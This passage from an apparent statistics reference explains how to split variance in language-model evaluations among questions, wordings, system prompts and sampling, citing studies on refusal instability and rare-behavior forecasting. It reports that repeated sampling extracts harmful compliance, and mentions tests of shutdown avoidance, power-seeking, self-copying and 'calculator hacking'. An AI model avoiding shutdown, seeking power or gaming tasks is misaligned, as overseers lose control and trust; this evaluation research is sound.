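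The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose a system prompt multiplies the odds of misbehavior by about seven on every question, raising one question from 0.5% to 3.5% and another from 27% to 73%. The prompt's effect differs greatly between the questions in percentage points, which is an interaction, but it is the same in log-odds, where the interaction is zero. The interaction between the companion prompt and the poem remains in log-odds, because the prompt multiplied the odds of sycophancy by 13.5 on the poem and by 2.25 on the capital.

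### Why a few repeats exaggerate the differences between cells

Nobody observes *p* itself, only the rate among *n* repeats. That observed rate has a sampling variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so the observed rates are more spread out than the true ones:

variance of observed rates = variance of *p* + average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Suppose every cell of model A has the same 2% rate of misbehavior and a tester draws ten answers from each. About 82% of the cells will show no misbehavior, 17% will show one case and the remaining 2% or so will show two or more. The tester might wrongly conclude that most cells are safe and some misbehave at least 10% of the time. Treating the observed rates as the true rates would attribute 10% of the variance to the cells, instead of none. With five answers per cell the figure would be 20%, and with one answer it would be 100%.

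The remedy is to subtract the expected noise, as with the mean squares. If *r* is a cell's observed rate, *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of its noise, and the analyst subtracts the average of these estimates over the cells. A logistic mixed model accounts for the noise when it estimates the variances, so it needs the individual answers or the counts, not just percentages.

### Two kinds of accuracy

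The same mathematics applies to right and wrong answers on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions that could have been in it. Choosing between the two is the same as choosing whether to treat the questions as fixed or random.

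The two models with a 2% failure rate have different error bars. Suppose a tester asks each model 1,000 questions once, under one system prompt. Model B's measured failure rate is exact for those questions, because asking again would give the same answers. As an estimate for all similar questions, it has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Model A's rate has a standard error of 0.44 points in both cases. Asking each question ten times would reduce model A's standard error to 0.14 points but leave model B's unchanged.

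Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of all the scores by the square root of the number of questions. Intervals calculated this way are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance. Keller and colleagues compared this approach with a generalized linear mixed model, the family that includes the logistic mixed model, on results from 22 leading language models. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST also notes that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

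Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard resemble models A and B in a milder form. One has word problems about small tables of data, and the other is judging whether arguments are logically valid. A set of the language models averaged about 83% on both, so average accuracy doesn't show how the tasks differ. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table problems, which also varied more in difficulty. On the logic problems, more of the variation was between answers to the same question.

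### Small samples

When each cell has only a few answers, its observed rate is too noisy to use on its own. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) address this with Bayesian multilevel models in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend these models particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The main idea is partial pooling, which means estimating each group's rate from both its own data and the other groups' data. The less data a group has, the more its estimate moves toward the others.

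How far a cell's estimated rate should move toward the average depends on how much the cells really differ. Suppose one of a cell's five answers shows the behavior, and the average rate over all cells is 2%. If the cells are nearly alike and account for only 2% of the variance, the best estimate for this cell is about 3.7%. If they account for half of the variance, the best estimate is 17%. These figures assume that the cells' rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.

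The beta distribution matters because real rates can cluster near 0% or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, much like model B. They found that a beta-binomial model fitted the results much better than an ordinary binomial model. Both included a term for each task's difficulty, but the beta-binomial also gave every combination of language model, task and reasoning effort its own success rate. Its better fit suggests that interactions accounted for part of the variation.

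Bayesian methods need a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. When a study has only a few system prompts, the prior for how much system prompts differ can strongly influence the answer. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst at least has to state this assumption, so others can criticize it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A company may test a few thousand inputs and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what happens at the larger scale. They call the rate *p* for a given input its elicitation probability, and they use it to define three kinds of risk:

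- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among *n* inputs.
- Behavior frequency is the fraction of inputs whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer when each of *n* inputs gets one answer.

The total risk of a bad answer can be high even if no single input is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 inputs has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

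The forecasts rely on a regularity in the highest probabilities. As the number of inputs grows, the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs typically has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in ten thousand. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. Continuing the pattern gives:

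| Number of inputs | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues fit a line through the ten highest values in the test set. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some were far off. A simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of extrapolating from the highest ones. It was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared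 with 34% for the extrapolation method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same help.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. For each question, they forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer under any system prompt, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

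All these forecasts assume that future inputs resemble the tested ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to come close to meeting that assumption at OpenAI by having an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. They then compared the rate of misbehavior with the rate after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behavior they call calculator hacking, and the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although they did better on most of the behaviors whose rates changed substantially. Because this design samples only one new reply per conversation, it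 can estimate the average rate *m* but can't show whether the failures come from a few conversations that make them likely or from chance.

### The tail of the distribution

Sampling the same input thousands of times shows how many inputs that seem safe occasionally produce harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also had a rate of 1.6% with the first method but 63.9% with the second, so two models that look equally safe in a standard test can differ when users try repeatedly.

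Counts of requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 are very sensitive to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly labels one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful would make 63% of the requests look unsafe even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. Their estimates of each request's probability of a harmful answer are probably more robust than these counts.

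They also had another model rephrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, and this often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. Estimates from 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request almost certainly ended up in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings more than for new requests.

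Estimates of how often a rare behavior occurs depend heavily on which inputs the tester samples. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random strings of tokens make a model write more than 20,000 tokens. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 54.5% with one way of generating the strings and 0.93% with another. They conclude that such a figure describes the model and the distribution of prompts together, not the model alone. They tested for very long output rather than harm, and ordinary users don't type random tokens, but a failure rate measured on harmful requests also depends on which requests the tester chose.

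Variance summarizes such a tail poorly. Suppose one model always misbehaves in one cell in 10,000 and never in the others, while a second never misbehaves in half the cells and does so 2% of the time in the rest. The variance of *p* between cells is about 0.0001 for both, even though the second model misbehaves 100 times as often overall and only the first has cells where it misbehaves every time.

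The variance is also hard to estimate when it comes from a few extreme cells. If a tester samples 1,000 cells from the first model, there is a 90% chance that none is bad, and the estimated variance is then zero. If the sample does include a bad cell, the estimate is at least ten times too high. Jones and colleagues' method wouldn't help when all 1,000 rates are zero, because it would have nothing to extrapolate from. It works only when the rates rise gradually toward the worst cells, so that moderately bad inputs in the test set help predict the worse ones outside it.

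## How much comes from sampling randomness?

How much repeats vary depends on the temperature and on how evenly the model divides its probability among different answers.

### From token probabilities to different answers

Suppose a model's reply to a risky request depends only on whether it opens with "Sorry" or "Sure". The table gives the chance of "Sure" for a request the model clearly leans toward refusing and for a borderline request.

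| Temperature | Clear request | Borderline request |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 47% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.3 nearly eliminates the variation for the clear request but hardly affects the borderline one. At zero, the model refuses both every time, so a tester can no longer tell them apart. But a slight change in wording that raised the chance of compliance with the borderline request from 49% to 51% would make the model comply with it every time.

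Real replies involve hundreds of draws. If the most likely token had a probability of 98% at every step, only 0.2% of 300-token replies would consist entirely of most likely tokens. Two replies to the same input therefore nearly always differ in their text, even when both are refusals. The sampling variance a study finds depends on whether it scores the text, the decision or something in between.

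Many services also exclude unlikely tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes nucleus sampling, a common method that draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen level. If that level is 95% and a model gives "Sorry" a 96% probability as its first token, the response will never open with "Sure". A test that uses such a cutoff can miss rare behavior that appears without it.

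### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

The variation that remains at temperature zero starts with rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The format has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds the total up to about 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1.

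These errors usually don't matter, because the most likely token stays ahead, but they do matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" explains why the order of addition changes. Horace He and collaborators published it in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. A server groups requests from different users into batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the software adds numbers. The same batch would usually give the same result each time, but traffic on the server varies, so a user's request lands in batches of different sizes. In the passage that Willison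 (2025) quotes, He's team calls this the main reason that nearly all language model services give inconsistent results.

According to Techzine, the team sent the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model often ran 20–50% slower. Fixing the random seed would not have made the answers identical, because that number determines the sequence of random draws but does not control rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Changing the number format can also change the output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a correction that reduces these differences but does not guarantee identical answers.

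Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, but did not vary with 32-bit numbers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was only 1.04 points, probably in part because errors average out over more questions. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied by less than two points even on the small set. Small early differences have more time to grow over a long chain of reasoning.

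Repeats at temperature zero are a poor substitute for repeats at the temperature people use. At temperature zero, answers vary only when rounding errors change the choice between nearly tied tokens, so a request that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time at temperature 1 would probably look safe. Joshi and colleagues argue that evaluators should care less about identical text and more about whether the distribution of answers stays the same across sets of runs.

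### Refusals that change from one attempt to the next

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how often sampling changes whether a model refuses. He sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections, to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, without a system prompt or any jailbreak text. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 answers in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

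The table shows the percentage of requests that received more than one label. Each of the first four columns covers five answers at a single temperature, and the last covers all 20.

| Model | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
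| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The study's main results are the figures of 18% to 28% in the last column, but these include the effect of changing the temperature as well as chance. The single-temperature columns come closer to measuring chance alone.

Many of the changes were mild. If partial help counts as a refusal, the average share of cases where the label changed falls from 24.9% to 11.4% across the four models. So in more than half of those cases, the label only moved between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as compliance instead, the average is 17.8%.

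Some kinds of request were much less stable than others. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. He suggests that the models lack a clear standard for whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. The percentages may not be exact, because the copyright, hacking and misinformation figures imply about 132 unstable requests, but Larsen's totals give at most about 125 for any single model. He may have counted some requests twice, because he assigned categories by matching keywords, or the category figures may combine several models.

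In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied fully at least once. This was often not a rare accident, since Larsen estimates that for half of those 454, a user would need on average two attempts or fewer to get the model to comply.

Some of the variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests at temperature zero, yet for 9 of those requests the judge gave the identical answers different labels. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at that temperature. If it were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 50 of the 81. For Llama 3.1, the judge gave mixed labels on only 1 of 643 such requests, so its inconsistency depends on the answers being judged.

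Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of labels. Keeping only the answers they agreed on reduced the share of requests with changing labels from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the drop as judge error, because the answers that judges dispute are often ones where the model itself was inconsistent.

### Why a flip rate is not a variance share

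The flip rate, the percentage of requests whose label changes between attempts, rises with the number of attempts. If a model has a 2% chance of complying with each request on any attempt, the label will change for 10% of requests after five attempts and 33% after 20, even though the model's behavior is the same. A request with one odd answer out of 20 also counts the same as a request with an even split.

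A variance share, unlike a flip rate, compares the variation among repeats with the variation among requests. Suppose a model complies half the time with a fifth of requests and always refuses the rest. Sampling then accounts for 56% of the variance. Suppose another model also complies half the time with a fifth of requests, but always complies with two-fifths and always refuses the other two-fifths. Sampling accounts for only 20% of its variance, because its requests differ more from one another. Both models have a flip rate of about 20% with 20 attempts per request.

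Larsen did not calculate variance shares, but his other results allow a rough estimate. The models fully complied about 6% of the time, which gives an average total variance of about 0.057 within a model. On average, 2.4% of the answers to a request disagreed with the majority label for that request, so the variance among repeats was between 0.012 and 0.024, or 20% to 45% of the total. This share includes the effects of temperature changes and judge errors as well as sampling. The rest comes from differences among requests. Larsen used no system prompt, so his data can't show how one would change these shares.

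### Chance or the choice of questions

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same division for tests with right and wrong answers. He calls the variation among repeats "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". His analysis covers over 100,000 pairs of models.

Wang mainly studies the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. Most of the effect of question difficulty cancels in this difference, as it does when comparing system prompts on the same questions. The remaining data noise is an interaction between model and question, because some questions suit one model better than the other.

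In these paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so the questions accounted for less than 20% of the variance. Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Nearly the same questions are hard for two such similar models, so the ratio there was about one to six, and the questions accounted for only about 3% of the variance.

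This is compatible with Messing's finding that differences among questions caused about 80% of the uncertainty in MMLU scores, because Messing studied average scores, where differences in question difficulty do not cancel out.

On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature made each answer more predictable, but it also increased the differences between questions, because the model got more of them consistently right or consistently wrong. The share of variation attributed to sampling therefore means little unless the study also reports the temperature.

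All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the sizes may be different for refusals or sycophancy.

### The unexplained quarter in ReasonBENCH

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each system 30 times on each of six sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. One part of the study compared ten reasoning strategies on a single model, and the other compared 12 models using a single strategy. Repeat effects explained 1.2% of the variance in the first part and 0.6% in the second. It seems at first that repeats hardly matter, but another 24.8% of the variance in the first part and 26.7% in the second remained unexplained.

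A repeat effect in this analysis is a shift in a whole run, as when a system's seventh pass through the tasks goes better than its sixth. When a model answers each question separately, its luck on one question doesn't affect its luck on the next, so most of the luck cancels within a run. With 50 to 109 questions in each set, independent chance on every question would produce repeat effects of only about 0.2–0.5%, not far from what the researchers found.

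The rest of the chance variation is in the quarter of the variance left unexplained. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that quarter after removing the effects of each question's difficulty and each system's particular strengths and weaknesses on it. It is therefore mostly the variation between one system's answers to the same question on different runs, which this reference calls sampling variance. Adding the repeat effects brings the total from chance to about 26% for strategies and 27% for models. The true figure for strategies may be as high as 32%, because the researchers attributed 5.7% of the variance to the number of tokens used, which also changes from run to run.

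Not all of this variation comes from randomly sampling tokens. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and scores varied about as much from run to run at 0 as at 0.7. They suggest batching, other server differences and random choices in the strategies as possible causes. But Larsen's flip rates fell by more than half on average when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0. His models wrote one short answer at a time, while the three strategies call a model repeatedly, so an early difference can affect every later step.

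Scoring errors also add to the variation. Some strategies have a model rate partial solutions, and on an arithmetic puzzle, replacing those ratings with correct ones made the results more consistent. For one of the six sets of tasks, a language model also graded the final answers, and the researchers acknowledge that inconsistent grading may have added to the variation.

### One set of answers, two sampling shares

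The sampling share can differ greatly between two measures of the same answers. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers from each model to each of ten versions of the prompt. They scored every answer for originality, from 1 to 5, and for fluency, the number of ideas it contained.

| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
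| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Part of the gap probably comes from averaging. An answer contained 48 ideas on average, and its originality score was the mean over all of them, so chance differences between ideas largely canceled out. Fluency, the number of ideas, is a single count, so it has no such averaging. The prompts also weren't designed to change that number, which helps explain why they had so little effect on it.

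Much of the variance in this table comes from differences between models. Someone testing a single model would leave that part out, and repeats would then account for about 18% of the remaining variance in originality and 69% in fluency.

The prompt share combines several kinds of change. Four of the ten versions made only minor changes, such as rephrasing or typing errors, and these had no significant effect on originality. Others gave advice, and one told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. That persona raised originality a great deal for some models and very little for Llama 3.3 70B, which is one source of the interaction. All ten versions asked about a plastic bottle, so the study can't separate the effect of the question. The researchers added no system prompt of their own. They used each provider's default settings, so differences between repeats also include any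 variation from the servers.

### When sampling matters

Most of the chance variation cancels out when results are averaged over many questions. The higher estimate of the variance among repeats for Larsen's models is 0.024. At that level, if a tester ran all 876 requests twice, the overall compliance rate would typically differ by less than one percentage point between the two runs, even though 11.4% of the requests sometimes got full compliance and sometimes didn't. Sampling more answers to the same requests would therefore make the overall rate only slightly more precise.

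Sampling randomness can still change which of two systems scores higher when their performance is close. On a set of 100 questions, the best strategy that Potatmitis and colleagues tested beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of paired runs. A researcher who ran each strategy once would have had almost a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win.

Chance matters most to someone who gets a single answer to a borderline request. One of Larsen's requests, for a copyrighted passage, produced ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers, so a tester who tried it once could have recorded any of these outcomes.

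## How much comes from the question and its wording?

Every question reaches the model in some particular wording. How much answers differ between questions is one component, and how much they differ between wordings of the same question is another. To estimate both, a tester needs at least two wordings per question, and repeats of each wording to separate out chance:

score = mean + question + wording within question + sampling

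Suppose a model gives harmful answers to one question 10% of the time with one wording and 30% with another. For a second question, the rates are 60% and 80%. The question then accounts for 25% of the variance in single answers, the wording for 4% and sampling for 71%. A tester who collected only one answer per wording couldn't separate wording from sampling, and could easily attribute the combined 75% to wording.

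Many studies keep the questions the same and change the template, which is the instruction and layout around every question. Changing the template can raise or lower the average score. It can also help on some questions and hurt on others, which may leave the average unchanged.

### Early studies of templates

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the way answer options are numbered. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, switching to another format made it lose by at least two points 14% of the time.

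The accuracy gap between the best and worst formats is a range, not a variance, and it grows with the number of formats tried. If the ten accuracies follow a bell curve, a gap of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the square of that is about 0.3% of the variance in whether a single answer is correct. Formatting can therefore change the order of models on a leaderboard even though its effect on average accuracy explains almost none of the variation in individual answers. The gap doesn't include changes that cancel out, where a new format makes some answers right and others wrong.

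In *State of What Art* (2024), Mizrahi and colleagues rephrased the instructions given to models, and both the models' scores and their ranking changed. They recommended averaging scores over many instructions to measure a model's robustness, but thought it better for product developers to compare models using the best instruction for each.

Running a full benchmark under many templates takes a lot of compute. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Polo, Xu and colleagues, introduces PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores over 100 templates from as many answers as two ordinary runs would take. In its simplest form, PromptEval treats the log-odds of a correct answer as a number for the template minus a number for the question's difficulty, and uses this formula to predict results for the combinations that weren't run. The formula has no interaction term, so it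 assumes that a template shifts the log-odds equally for every question. That may be good enough for estimating each template's average score, but it can't show which questions a template affects most.

### How much of the sensitivity came from scoring

Early studies often scored a model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the listed options, or by searching its answer for an exact string. In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that these methods marked correct answers wrong when a prompt template changed how the model phrased them. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one.

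Scores were much more stable with the judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognized equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge, so rules can also produce stable scores if they are flexible enough.

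Average scores can stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. For 50 questions from each benchmark, human annotators checked one model's answers under all 12 templates. The answers were either all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions overall, and for 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond.

The same annotations allow a rough split of the variance. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which here measures agreement between templates rather than raters. For right-or-wrong scores, it nearly equals the question's share of the variance. It ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 across the six benchmarks, which leaves 21–33% for the templates and any remaining chance. The models always chose the most likely next token, so chance probably contributed little. The researchers conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, which fits the averages better than the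 individual answers.

### Wordings nested within questions

*Brittlebench* splits the variance of right-or-wrong answers into three parts:

total variance = variance of the questions' averages + average variance among a question's wordings + average variance among repeats

The researchers applied each kind of alteration, including typos, deleted words, extra quotation marks and paraphrases, to every question. They treat the altered versions as nested within questions, which puts the general effect of each kind of alteration in the same component as effects specific to single questions. For example, that component includes the general loss from typos, which lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 7.5 points. A crossed analysis could separate the general effects from the question-specific ones.

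The researchers ran each altered question only once, so they couldn't estimate the variance among repeats. Any chance variation is therefore counted as prompt variation, which makes the reported prompt component an upper bound. In the example with harmful answers, the same design would give an upper bound of 75%, although the true share due to wording is 4%. The bound is much closer to the true share when repeats hardly vary, which the researchers assume was roughly the case for their models.

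The prompt component made up about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than 25% for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Its share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, but differences between questions accounted for more of the variance on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

These shares cover much more than wording in the ordinary sense. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful change to spelling or spacing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, but the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. Paraphrases had similarly small effects on most of the other models, though GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. The alterations also include adding a persona, which falls outside what this reference means by wording. The persona lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 28.7%. With paraphrases alone, the prompt share would probably have been smaller for most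 models.

Scoring may have added to the variation here too. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7% when the prompt contained worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, well below the 20–25% expected from guessing on questions with four or five options. Many of its answers probably didn't contain an option letter in the required format.

### Instructions and option symbols

Researchers who give personality questionnaires to language models usually want to measure the effect of a persona. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) compared that effect with the effects of supposedly irrelevant changes to the prompt. It used every combination of five personas, five wordings of each persona, five instructions, five wordings of each questionnaire statement and five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5 or A–E. This gave 3,125 prompts per statement for each of the 13 open-weight models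 tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers read the probability that the model gave to each of the five options, so sampling added no noise. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities as how far, on average, probability has to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If one prompt makes the model certain to answer 3 and another makes it certain to answer 4, the distance is 1. For most models, prompts meant to be equivalent produced distances between 0.5 and 1.

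To calculate a component's share, the researchers squared the distances between all pairs of prompts and measured how much variation remained among prompts with the same version of that component:

share = 1 − (variation within versions / total variation)

Schwager and colleagues calculated each share separately, so the shares need not add up to the total. Suppose a model answers 5 when a polite instruction comes with numbers or a curt one with letters, and answers 1 for the other two combinations. The instruction and the symbols each have a share of zero, but together they determine every answer. They did not estimate such interactions, although they attribute large parts of the variation to them.

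In most models, the instruction and the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the statement or the persona did. The persona's share of the variation grew with model size, but even in the 14-billion-parameter models, the irrelevant changes together explained more variation than the persona for some statements. This comparison leaves out interactions and depends on the five personas, which may have little to do with the traits the questionnaire measures. The researchers analyzed each statement separately, so the shares don't show how much answers differ from one statement to another.

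### Measuring prompt variation at temperature zero

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* estimates sampling variation and prompt variation separately for 12 models and ten questions from an international values survey. The questions stayed the same, while the system prompt used ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The prompt variation therefore comes from the wording and tone of the system prompt, not the wording of the question.

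For the open-weight models, the researchers measured sampling variation at temperature 1 and prompt variation at temperature zero. The lower temperature was meant to keep chance out of the prompt component, but at zero only a change in the model's most likely answer counts. Suppose that a model chooses between 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale:

| Chance of answering 8 under two system prompts | Difference in average answer | Difference at temperature zero |
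|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 5% and 45% | 0.40 | 0 |

Temperature zero exaggerates the effect of the prompt in the first row and hides it in the second, so the result isn't a reliable estimate of how much prompts matter at the temperature people use. A better design would draw two answers per system prompt at the normal temperature and subtract the variance between repeats. With 30 system prompts, that takes 60 answers per question for each model, compared with the 40 the researchers collected.

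The temperature settings for the commercial models are less clear. One passage gives the providers' default temperatures for every stage, but another gives temperature zero for the prompt variants. If the defaults applied, the prompt component already contains sampling noise, and adding the sampling component counts that noise twice. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of the other 29 system prompts. Some of those changes could be due to chance, because the study records that model's sampling variation as zero without really measuring it.

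The study also adds standard deviations, whereas the usual method is to add variances. Standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 therefore combine to 1.4 instead of 1.0. The researchers chose to add standard deviations to get an upper bound on the noise. By that measure, noise exceeded the differences between models in 42% of the combinations of model and question. Adding variances would give a lower percentage.

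### How a rewriting model can pass for a persona

Researchers often use a language model to write their paraphrases, and its habits can affect the results. Priest (2026) measured this in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using consumer complaints about financial companies. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles. The styles imitated people of different ages, locations, education levels and social positions, so each conveyed a user persona without stating it. Priest instructed the models to preserve every fact.

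A third model, Jev, which returns probabilities instead of writing text, then gave the probability of each of three outcomes for the complaint: no action, a correction without payment, or a payment. Priest repeated this with the outcomes listed in all six orders and fitted a crossed random-effects model to the probability of a payment. The shares below divide up only the variation within a complaint, not the differences between complaints.

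| Source | Share of variance within a complaint |
|---|---|
| Persona effects shared by both sets of rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| Combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Order of the outcomes, and noise | 12% |

The 47% means that all 36 versions of a complaint tended to shift together depending on which model wrote them. The 39% probably comes mostly from particular paraphrases, but it could include persona effects that differ between the two rewriting models. Separating these would require two rewrites per persona from the same model.

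With only one rewriting model, the 47% would disappear from the analysis, because all versions of a complaint would have the same writer. The 39% would merge with the persona effects. The persona, alone and in combination with the complaint, would then seem to explain about 76% of the remaining variance, but only about 3% would be persona effects that also appear in a second model's rewrites. If one model had written the young versions and the other the old ones, the comparison between ages would also have included the difference between the two writers.

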